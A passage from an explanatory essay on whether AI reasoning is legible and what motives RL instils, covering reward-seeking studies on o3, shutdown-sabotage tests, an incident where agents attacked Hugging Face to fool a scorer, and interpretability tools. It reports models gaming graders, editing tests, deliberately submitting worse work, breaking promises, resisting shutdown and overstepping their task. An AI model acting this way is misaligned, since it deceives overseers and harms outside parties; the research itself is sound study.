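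The evidence so far suggests that keeping a model's reasoning in recognisable English reduces its performance only slightly. There is less evidence on the effect of keeping the English words' meanings fixed, and counting foreign words can't measure whether those meanings change. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same problems for a long time, rewarding only one for readability. A weaker model could then rewrite the other copy's reasoning in plain English, and that copy would finish the problems from the rewritten text. If it still got the right answers, its strange words had contributed nothing that plain English could not. A large drop in accuracy would be more worrying, although some of it could come from the unfamiliar wording.

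### Readable text that the answer does not depend on

Even clear reasoning may have little to do with the model's answer. For example, a language model can give a false account of how it did a simple sum. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) examined how RL affects the connection between reasoning and answer. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on 40 kinds of puzzle, including geometry, small sudokus and operations on grids of numbers, and took two measurements both before and after training.

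The first measurement, causal importance, asks how much the answer changes if the model has to stop reasoning early. Suppose a chain of thought has T tokens. After the first k of them, the researchers force an answer and record the probability, p_k, that the model gives to the answer it eventually chose. They compare this with p_T, the probability after the whole chain, and average the differences:

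$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. Here, each distribution consists of the chances of giving and not giving that answer. In bits, JS runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a chain has four tokens and the probability of the final answer goes 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9. The distance between 0.1 and the final 0.9 is about 0.53, so the score is (0.53 + 0.53 + 0 + 0)/4, or about 0.27. If the probability had been 0.9 all along, the score would be 0, and the reasoning would have made no difference.

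The other measurement, sufficiency, is whether someone else could get the answer from the reasoning. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears in the text, then have a separate model work it out twice, once with the original question and once without. If both attempts agree, the reasoning counts as sufficient. A chain of thought containing only "apply each operation in order and read off the result" would normally fail, because nobody could use it without the question. The test is lenient, since text can pass without including every step.

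RL made the model more accurate, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. By the end of training, 18 tasks had a causal importance below 0.1. Yu and colleagues interpret scores near zero to mean that the model had in effect settled on its answer before it began to reason. That interpretation may be too strong for some tasks. If a model worked out the answer in the first four tokens of a hundred and spent the rest checking it, the score would be only about 0.02, even though those four tokens mattered a great deal.

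A second experiment supports their interpretation. The researchers trained the model again on the same tasks, but made it answer immediately. On the tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the version that answered immediately did better than the version that reasoned, by about 5 percentage points on average. On the other tasks, the version that reasoned did better by about 18 points. The model had therefore learned to do some of the puzzles without written reasoning, and kept writing it because the format required it.

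Sufficiency tended to rise on the tasks where accuracy improved most, particularly where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Causal importance was not significantly related to the size of the accuracy gain. Reasoning that was clear on a task before RL usually stayed clear, which is another sign that a model's habits before RL affect the result.

The researchers reduced both problems on eight tasks with scores near zero by first training the model on a few explanations written by a stronger model, without the final answers. On a grid puzzle, for example, the model learned to write out steps that anyone can check: mirroring 8 5 5 and 7 6 4 gives 5 5 8 and 4 6 7, and keeping the last two columns leaves 5 8 and 6 7. With 64 explanations, causal importance after RL was about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without them, and sufficiency was about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Larger sets of explanations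 also raised final accuracy, from around 30% to between 50% and 63%.

Adding either measurement to the reward also worked, with no clear loss of accuracy. A model could cheat on sufficiency by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers repeated the test after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the improvement remained. These were small models that had not previously learned to reason at length, so the proportions may differ in large models. But the results show that a model can improve at a task while its explanations become less relevant to how it does the task.

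High scores would not make an explanation fully faithful either. Suppose a model recommends a medicine because of a hint in the question, but writes a sound medical argument for it. Causal importance could be high if the model relies on the argument to settle its answer. Sufficiency could also be high, because another reader could reach the same recommendation from the text alone. The explanation would still omit the hint that determined what the model argued for.

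### Reasoning in activations

When the model solves a puzzle without writing anything, it is reasoning in its activations. To produce a token, a language model passes its input through a fixed series of layers, and whatever it computes on the way exists only as numbers. The number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another before the model writes something down. In the usual design, a result from the last layer can return to the first only as a token, so the model has to write down some of its results when a problem needs a long series of dependent steps.

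Those results need not appear in the text. Each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers, and later passes can draw on activations from earlier ones. Jose suggested that some of QwQ's illegible words might help in this way, by giving the model more chances to compute, even though the words contain none of the reasoning. If so, translating them would not reveal the reasoning.

A more radical design would feed activations straight back into the model in place of a written token. Researchers have experimented with this design, which could let a model carry more information from one step to the next. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities can convey at most about 17 bits, while a list of 5,000 activations stored at 16 bits each can hold up to 80,000 bits. Such a model could keep several half-finished ideas without putting any of them into words. People who wanted to follow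 its reasoning would have to decode the activations, as they do with AlphaZero.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. This could happen because the model's words have drifted in meaning, because its explanations leave out what decided the answer, or because it can do more reasoning between one word and the next without writing it down. Training on examples of clear reasoning might correct the first two problems, but it would help much less with the third, since a model that no longer needs to write a step down can describe it clearly without using the description to reach its answer.

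## Experiments and incidents that bear on motives

A model's written reasoning may leave out what decided its answer, so researchers who want to know its motives also have to watch what it does. Behaviour is imperfect evidence too, because two systems with different goals can act identically throughout training and act differently only when circumstances change.

### The coin at the end of the level

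The standard demonstration is the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which rewarded agents only for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged enemies skilfully but mostly ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

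Training did not distinguish heading for the coin from heading right, just as it did not distinguish the goal square from red things in Turner's maze. More levels of the same kind would not have helped. Test scores can also make an agent seem to have learned the goal better than it has. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, an agent with this training still got the coin in 59.13% of the levels, but a program that chose at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%, just by running into it. In one level the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

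Slightly more varied training can fix the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level, and their agent then found coins anywhere. Other cases required more variation. In a maze where the cheese always lay in the top right corner, agents learned to go to the corner, and they kept doing so until training had scattered the cheese over quite a large area.

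Designers also have to know which two things to separate. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although its training had not favoured colour over shape.

A fourth experiment rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, with two chests for every key, and the agents learned to collect them as an instrumental goal. In the test there were two keys for every chest, and the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the spare keys were useless.

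All these agents began with random weights and learned from the screen and the reward, so they show what problem-solving produces without human text. They learned rules of thumb such as "go right" and "pick up keys" rather than human motives or a desire for reward. These rules are easy to understand once somebody has rearranged the level. Even then, a network may not have a single goal. Langosco and colleagues found that the part of the CoinRun network that chose moves had substituted a direction for the coin, while the part that forecast reward had substituted a location.

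### Reasoning about the grader

A language model could adopt the goal of doing whatever the grader rewards, which the CoinRun agent could not represent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this reward-seeking. It defines the term as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. In the study, "grader" also covers a test's scoring program or a monitor that watches the model in use.

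A model that cheats is not necessarily a reward-seeker, because cheating can be a habit, as in Mallen and Shlegeris's kludge. Thinking about the grader does not make it one either, because it might work out what the grader will reward and then ignore that.

Designers can move a coin away from a wall to see which one a model pursues, but they can't write a training problem that separates what the grader prefers from what earns reward. A model that correctly guesses the grader's preferences will score well on every problem, however varied the problems are. If the grader always rewards what the developers intended, a model that seeks reward will look the same as one that shares their intentions.

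The difference occasionally shows by accident or in a contrived test. The same team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a version of o3 from late in its RL, before any safety training. A user asked it for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like a stray block of metadata indicating that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. In another test, a model found a grading file that checked for a particular piece of code. The model then inserted that code into its program, where it had no use.

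The researchers chose these examples because they are striking. They also report that on tests designed to bring out such behaviour, an early and a late version of o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and acted for the grader's benefit in 39–42%. The second figure is higher, so the model must sometimes have acted for the grader without writing about it.

Telling a model what its grader wants is a poor way to test whether it is trying to please the grader, because a capable model may suspect that it is being tested. One model that had to choose between users and a grader passed such a test by siding with the users, but explained that graders would reward this choice.

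### The grader gap

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed before testing it. For each belief, they had another model write about 4,600 documents, including news articles, company memos and textbooks, that treated the belief as an established fact. They then trained the model further on those documents. The documents described what the grader or some other party preferred, but never how an AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

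A model's response to a single new belief turned out to be hard to interpret. Suppose a model learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in code, and starts using them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In a pilot experiment, a model that researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership changed its code after reading about a fictional European law, because it concluded that the leadership must support the law.

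To rule this out, the researchers set two parties against each other. In Python, the programming language they used, text can go inside single or double quotation marks and the program runs identically. They trained one copy of the model to believe that the grader prefers double marks and the leadership single ones. Another copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is

$$\text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

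where f is the use of double marks, ¬f is the use of single ones, G is the grader and D is the other party. The first term is how often the first copy uses double marks, and the second is how often the other copy does. If the rates are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. If the model followed the leadership, the rates would be the other way round and the gap would be −40. A model that cared about neither party would have a gap of about 0, even if it had a strong habit of using double marks, because both copies would share the habit.

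When averaging over many tasks, the researchers used a version based on odds:

$$\Delta_f = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the same two rates. A rise from 52% to 60% gives about 0.33, while a rise from 90% to 98% gives about 1.69, because the odds increase from 9:1 to 49:1. Without this adjustment, a model that already used double marks nearly always would appear insensitive just because its rate had little room to rise.

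To check the method on models with known loyalties, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to please the user, the grader or the leadership. On short programming tasks, each version showed the largest gaps in favour of the party it had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader instead. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to its training, since the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role least well. They may be right, but the same kind of explanation could be given whenever the method failed.

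A better check came from two models that Redwood Research had trained by RL on programming problems until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared each model with its original version on a choice between two ways of building a list. The average grader gap rose from 33 points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently formed the impression that the training had affected Kimi less deeply. The documents did not mention editing tests, so learning one way to cheat had apparently made the models more attentive to the grader's preferences even on minor points of coding style.

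### The rise during o3's training

The main experiment used four versions of o3 saved at different points in an RL run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The researchers formed all six possible pairs from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law. For each pair, they used three matters of coding style with two directions each, and they trained a separate copy of each version for every combination. This produced 36 copies of each version, or 144 in all, which they tested on 14 sets of programming tasks.

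The average gap grew from the early versions to the late ones in the pairings that included the grader, but changed comparatively little in the other three. This counts against the explanation that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents, since that should also have made them more responsive in a conflict between, say, users and the leadership. The growth was clear on short programming tasks but much less certain on a set of longer, more realistic ones.

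The researchers then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but the task turned out to require it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards completing the task at any cost while the leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
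|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership would object, wrote "This is explicit deception", and went ahead. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could succeed by falsifying a report to regulators.

The 87% is close to how often the late version broke its promise before reading any of the documents. Most of the effect therefore came from the other copy, which became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task done. This is still worrying because a developer who tested that copy would see it keep its word 91% of the time and would have no way of knowing that its honesty depended on a belief about scoring.

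Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that these results come from one RL run of one family of models, and mostly from short tasks. They had to adjust the documents and training repeatedly before the method worked reliably, so a gap of zero on a new model could mean either that the model is not a reward-seeker or that it never adopted the belief. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody checked. o3 had already learned about graders and tests from human text, so the rise shows what RL did to a model that had those concepts.

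The results also fall short of what Turner said would prove him wrong. When the late version of o3 broke its promise, it did so to complete the task, and it did not interfere with the grader. The model that answered 4 came closer to taking reward without doing the task, but the evidence for this is a single transcript.

A large gap also doesn't show whether approval is a model's final goal, as it could be for Mallen and Shlegeris's fitness-seeker, or a means to another goal, as it is for their schemer. Both do what they think will score well when somebody is scoring. The method is better at identifying a kludge, which should have a small gap however badly it behaves.

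To separate a fitness-seeker from a schemer, researchers would need to change a different belief. They could use documents to teach one copy of a model that high scores protect it from further changes, and another copy that scores are recorded but never used in training. If the model's final goal is approval, both copies should keep seeking high scores. If it seeks approval only to avoid being changed, the second copy should lose interest. The test would fail if the model realized the documents were fabricated, and Højmark and colleagues expect this problem to grow as models improve.

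### Models that interfered with their own shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran a test that many people took as evidence of a survival instinct. Each model solved a series of maths problems on a computer. Partway through, it received a message that requesting the next problem would shut the computer down. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* reports that o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs when instructed to allow it, and in 79 of 100 without that instruction. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI always complied when given the instruction.

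Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which order to follow, since the user had also told them to finish the problems. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test they ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each set of instructions. They counted even a pause to save its work as a failure to comply.

| What the model was told | Complied at once |
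|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown overrides every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers | 100% |

With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate in that set-up is probably below 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 runs each. When Gemini failed to comply, its chain of thought contained statements that it needed to complete its task or avoid losing its progress.

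The last row is the most informative because resistance disappeared once the task was done, as expected if survival is only a means to completing the task. The fourth row supports the same interpretation, since the prospect of permanent replacement made no difference.

One critic replied that, even on this explanation, a model that protects itself because shutdown would interrupt its work is reasoning like Russell's coffee robot, and a clear instruction merely outweighs that reasoning in one case. The critic added that nobody can write such an instruction for every useful but unwelcome step a model might think of. A member of the DeepMind team answered that reasoning about one task doesn't show that RL has given models a general tendency to preserve themselves. Palisade had not claimed that models have a survival drive either, so the two teams disagree less than the headlines suggested. They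 do differ on how easily instructions remove the behaviour, because Palisade's clearer instructions reduced the resistance without eliminating it.

The test may also be too artificial to reveal much about survival. In 89% of the runs where Gemini was warned about the shutdown but still didn't comply, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. How a model acts in what it takes to be a game needn't show how it would act if something it valued were really at stake. The models tested are from 2025, and companies have since trained their successors for much longer tasks.

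### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. It intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and chains of thought for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

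Each agent had to retrieve a secret piece of text by exploiting a particular flaw, but OpenAI had unintentionally made some of the tasks impossible. Within hours, the agents found a general way to work out the secret text without using the flaw. They held back their answers because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for not using the flaw. Much of what followed, including the attack, was an attempt to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

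The investigators used an AI system to classify why 100 of the agents joined the attack, allowing several reasons for each. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for roughly 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they warn that the two main motives were hard to tell apart. The evidence also comes from chains of thought, which may be incomplete.

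Even so, the incident separates wanting the right answer from wanting the scorer to accept it, two goals that usually coincide. An agent that wanted only the right answer could have stopped after the first few hours. These agents wanted the scorer to accept the answer, and they shaped their behaviour around a false belief about the scorer. This fits the definition of reward-seeking well, and it happened outside an experiment on motives. The incident had no comparison group of agents that believed the scorer would accept any correct answer, but Højmark and colleagues' method could supply one.

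The agents' treatment of one another is harder to explain. Many shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but would help the others learn more about the scorer. One agent with plenty of computing time left hesitated, then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Like many of the volunteers, it believed that the scorer would disqualify it anyway, so it may have had little to lose. But an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help, while one that cared about the success of every copy of the model might have.

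Many agents also recognised that the attack went beyond their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. The agents put much more effort into deceiving the scorer than into deceiving people.

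Most of this activity came from an unreleased OpenAI model that the investigators call highly persistent. Greenblatt (2026) estimates in a summary of the findings that the released model GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of it. It is therefore unclear how far the behaviour would extend to other models.

### A learned character or a pursuit of reward

AI researchers interpret this kind of evidence in two main ways. In the first, a language model plays a character. Pretraining teaches it to continue text by all sorts of writers, and later training selects and adjusts one kind, such as a helpful assistant. The model's motives are then roughly the ones such a character would have. In the second, a long period of reinforcement learning builds something new, which works out what will earn reward and does it whether or not any person would behave that way, though it may still talk like a friendly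 assistant.

The Hugging Face agents often sounded like characters. They joined in because everyone else was doing it, felt bound by promises to their team, and debated what was fair. Fortune (2026) describes similar evidence from University of California research, in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggest that the models may have been following patterns in human writing, where people protect those they love and sometimes strangers. An agent that pursued only its own reward would have no obvious reason to protect other models.

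The way cheating spreads is also easier to explain by character than by reward alone. Højmark and colleagues cite experiments in which models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Researchers could partly prevent this by telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable. The model was rewarded for the same trick either way, so if reward alone shaped its motives, permission should have made little difference. Permission changed only the meaning of the act, much as a person who cuts a corner with permission has no reason to conclude that they are dishonest.

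The rise in o3's grader gap favours the second reading. The model's sensitivity to the grader grew as RL went on, extended to quotation marks, and outweighed what the model believed its developers wanted. If RL had only made an assistant character more diligent, that character should have become more responsive to users as well. Words also changed meaning in o3's chain of thought, which suggests that RL was moving the model away from the way people write.

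However, the character reading can explain much of this. Human writing contains many characters who care about the mark and not the subject, and RL may have selected one of them. A student who finds the answer key might well copy a 4 from it even when the question asks for an odd number. Anthropic reported that a version of its Claude Mythos model obtained the right answers without permission, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was concerned with how the grader would react, but wanting to avoid suspicion is a familiar motive in crime novels.

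The first reading explains nothing if any behaviour can be attributed to some character, so it needs to make predictions that could fail. One such prediction is that motives should change with the role. Researchers could test this by measuring the grader gap while a model acts as an assistant, then while it writes as a novelist or a civil servant. If the gap comes from a character, it should shrink when the model plays someone who doesn't care about scores. If RL has trained the model to pursue reward in general, the gap should stay about the same in every role that somebody might be grading. Højmark and colleagues found that the gap varies between kinds of task, but they did not vary the role.

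The two readings have different implications for whether people could understand such a model. If its motives belong to a character, our experience with people is a reasonable guide to its behaviour, including its excuses and loyalties. If RL has replaced those motives with a pursuit of reward, the model may be simpler to describe but harder to anticipate, because its behaviour will depend on its beliefs about the grader, which can be wrong. The evidence suggests that current models are a mixture. The agents at Hugging Face relentlessly pursued high scores, but they also worked as a team.

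A system trained only on problems would have no human characters to draw on. It would also start without the idea of a grader, which language models get from text, so even reward-seeking, the less human of the two readings, depends partly on human writing. The CoinRun agent fits neither reading. A more capable system of that kind could become a reward-seeker only if its experience let it discover that something was scoring it.

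For language models, the most direct evidence would come from training records. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators of future incidents to ask whether the misbehaviour can be traced to particular RL runs that reinforced it. If the behaviour appeared only in versions of the model saved after such a run, investigators could examine what the run rewarded, and whether it had made the model more attentive to how it was graded or given it a different character altogether.

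## What interpretability tools recover from large language models

Training records can show what a run rewarded, but anything the model learned about its grader has to be found in its activations, if it can be found at all. Researchers have several tools for reading activations in large language models. Some can find only concepts that people chose in advance, while others might find a concept that nobody has named. All the models discussed here learned from human text before any RL, so none of this evidence comes from models trained only by problem-solving, and some of the tools work only because the model already knows human words.

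### Splitting activations into features

A language model has thousands of activations at each layer but appears to use far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, it represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations and lets these directions overlap, which works if only a few concepts are active at once. Each activation then contributes to many unrelated concepts, so examining activations one at a time reveals little.

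A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo the overlap. Researchers record a layer's activations on a large amount of text, then train the autoencoder to rebuild each list of activations, x, from a few entries in a dictionary of directions. Training lowers the loss

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

where dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary and fᵢ, which can't be negative, is how strongly the autoencoder uses it. Researchers call each entry a feature. The squared term penalises mistakes in rebuilding the activations, and λ sets the penalty for using features.

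Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0) for French text, (0, 1) for legal text and (0.6, 0.8) for French legal text. The activations (1.2, 1.6) equal both 1.2 times the French direction plus 1.6 times the legal one, and 2 times the French legal direction. The penalty is 2.8λ for the pair and 2λ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. If the dictionary had only the French and legal directions, the autoencoder would have used both. The features it finds therefore depend partly on the dictionary size and penalty that researchers chose, and the model itself might not represent the subject in either way.

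The autoencoder is trained without a list of concepts to look for, so it can find one that has no human name. People or another model must then infer what each feature represents from the texts that activate it most. An unnamed concept might appear as a feature whose examples clearly belong together for a reason nobody can state, like the factor behind falling lifespans that Cappelen and Dever imagined. But a hurried reader might give it the nearest familiar label or dismiss it as noise. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) that features can also leave unpredictable gaps. A concept that rarely occurs in the autoencoder's training text may get no feature at all, which is a problem if the concept is part of a plan that the model rarely represents.

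### Tracing how a model adds

*Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic in 2025, introduced a way to find which active features led to a model's answer, which a list of those features doesn't show. Researchers build a replacement model, in which a network of sparse features imitates some of the original's components. For a single prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. A feature with a strength of 2, linked to a later feature by a weight of 0.5, contributes 1 to it. Researchers then draw the features as points and the larger contributions as arrows, producing an attribution graph that leads from the prompt to the answer.

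Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, adds 36 and 59. The graph had two main routes. The model used one to estimate the size of the answer, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. It used the other to work out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the two routes give 95, and any estimate between 90 and 100 would be accurate enough, because 95 is the closest number ending in 5.

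When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It presumably learned this explanation from people's writing, since that is how people explain addition. It learned to add separately, by whatever method lowered the loss. Its explanation is legible and mathematically correct, but not faithful to how it got the answer. The explanation isn't necessarily a lie, since the model may have no way to observe how it adds.

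Once traced, the real method is easy to understand, as the points on circles were in the small arithmetic networks. An attribution graph can also help with a feature that has no name by showing what activates it and what it leads to. But Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a good graph shows only part of the computation. The graph also treats the model's attention to earlier words as given, so it can show that the model used a fact from the second paragraph without explaining why the model's attention drew on it.

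Graphs are useful for checking a specific suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 use a calculating tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had given a different answer. The graph showed that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that, because a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active when the model processed the question, and it outweighed the feature for the tool's result.

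### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on using sparse autoencoders to recognise harmful intent in users' requests. Simple probes were almost perfect, even on kinds of request missing from their training data. Classifiers built from a few sparse autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Later that year it announced a broader change, from trying to reverse-engineer networks to choosing problems that matter for safety and trying the simplest methods first.

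The task suited probes, since researchers could name harmful intent and had labelled examples of it. An autoencoder has to divide its dictionary among everything in its training text, and it loses whatever it fails to reconstruct. The result is therefore a good reason to use a probe for a motive that people can already describe, but it is weak evidence about how to find motives they haven't thought of. An ordinary probe can't find something people haven't thought of. Schut and colleagues' search of AlphaZero could, because it compared lines of play instead of labels.

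Anthropic has continued to use autoencoder features to choose which transcripts people should read. *Section 4b*, a reader's notes on the system card (a published safety report) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, describes a search through transcripts from the model's later training. The company picked features for concepts such as deception and distress, then flagged transcripts where one of them was in the top 1% of its range. A feature needn't be very accurate for this purpose, because a false alarm wastes only some reading time, but nobody reads the transcripts it misses.

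### The part that can be put into words

Another approach is to look for whatever a model is ready to say, including things it never does say. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built a tool for this called the Jacobian lens. A small change to a model's activations slightly alters the chance of every token it might write, now or later. The researchers calculated these effects and averaged them over a thousand texts:

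$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here h with the subscripts ℓ and t is the list of activations at layer ℓ for the token at position t. The other h is the list at the final layer, for the same token or a later one. A known rule converts final-layer activations into tokens, so J gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at layer ℓ. Averaging removes effects peculiar to one text and leaves directions that generally make the model more likely to mention the corresponding word.

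In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens gave mostly meaningless readings in the first third of the layers. In the middle layers, about 25 of these word directions were typically active at once. After subtracting what random directions would explain, they accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

This small share had a large effect on the model's answers. When Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the model's "spider" direction for its "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed a hidden step of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

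Swapping the animals worked at earlier layers than swapping the numbers did, so the model seems to have used the animal before it had worked out the number. This is evidence against the objection that the "spider" direction might just contain a little of "8". In another example, Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top of the readings in that order, although the model never wrote out its steps.

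Gurnee and colleagues also found the model's representation of a hidden step without using the lens, and split it into the part along word directions and the remainder. The word part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. That 28% fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the change from spreading to the word directions. For this kind of reasoning, the answer depends mostly on the part of the representation that the model could put into words.

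A model can use an internal representation for some tasks but not others. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage and researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could tell that somebody had inserted a French sentence.

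The model can use information that doesn't appear in the readings. It can continue a passage with a fixed line width and break its lines in about the right place, so it must keep track of their length. The lens showed no numbers while the model did this. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the lens did show numbers, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

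The researchers then removed the ten strongest word directions at every token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. Over the widest range, this reduced accuracy on questions with a hidden step to nearly zero, but hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less if the model could write out its working. This fits the idea that written reasoning can replace computation the model would otherwise have to do internally.

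Much of what lies outside the word directions seems to be grammar and bookkeeping, judging by the autoencoder features there, so the 90% figure doesn't mean that 90% of a model's thinking is incomprehensible. But the line-length example shows that a model can also use a skill there without any relevant word becoming active. Long practice on one kind of problem might move more of a model's reasoning into that part, as practice does for a person learning to drive. One could check this by repeating the spider test on versions of a model saved during RL, using the kind of problem it was practising. If exchanging the hidden step gradually stopped changing the answer while accuracy stayed high, the reasoning would have moved to where the lens can't detect it.

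The lens can't directly find a concept that has no name, because it has one direction for each token in the vocabulary. At best, such a concept would appear as a cluster of related words. The lens may also miss familiar concepts. Swapping number words worked poorly in some tests, and Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the word directions or just represents them in a way the lens doesn't detect. A word's absence from the readings is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using the idea. The tool can be used without access to Anthropic's models, and *J-Space*, an article on the study, reproduces a small example on an open model.

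### Descriptions in sentences

A list of words such as "grader", "mislead" and "avoid" doesn't show whether the model plans to mislead the grader or to avoid doing so. Chalmers raised this problem for any list of active concepts. Some researchers have therefore trained language models to describe activations in sentences.

In one version, called an activation oracle, a model receives another model's activations and answers questions about them. Researchers train it on cases where they know the answer, for example because they told the other model what to talk about. It then has to generalise to the cases that matter, where nobody knows the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by ten percentage points in either direction. The oracles also confidently made things up. When asked about a model's response to a question on bypassing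 electronic locks, one gave an irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names.

The same team's natural language autoencoder doesn't need known answers. It consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives a list of activations h and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations, producing ĥ. The verbalizer learns by RL, with a higher reward the closer ĥ is to h. The researchers measure success as

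$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2},$$

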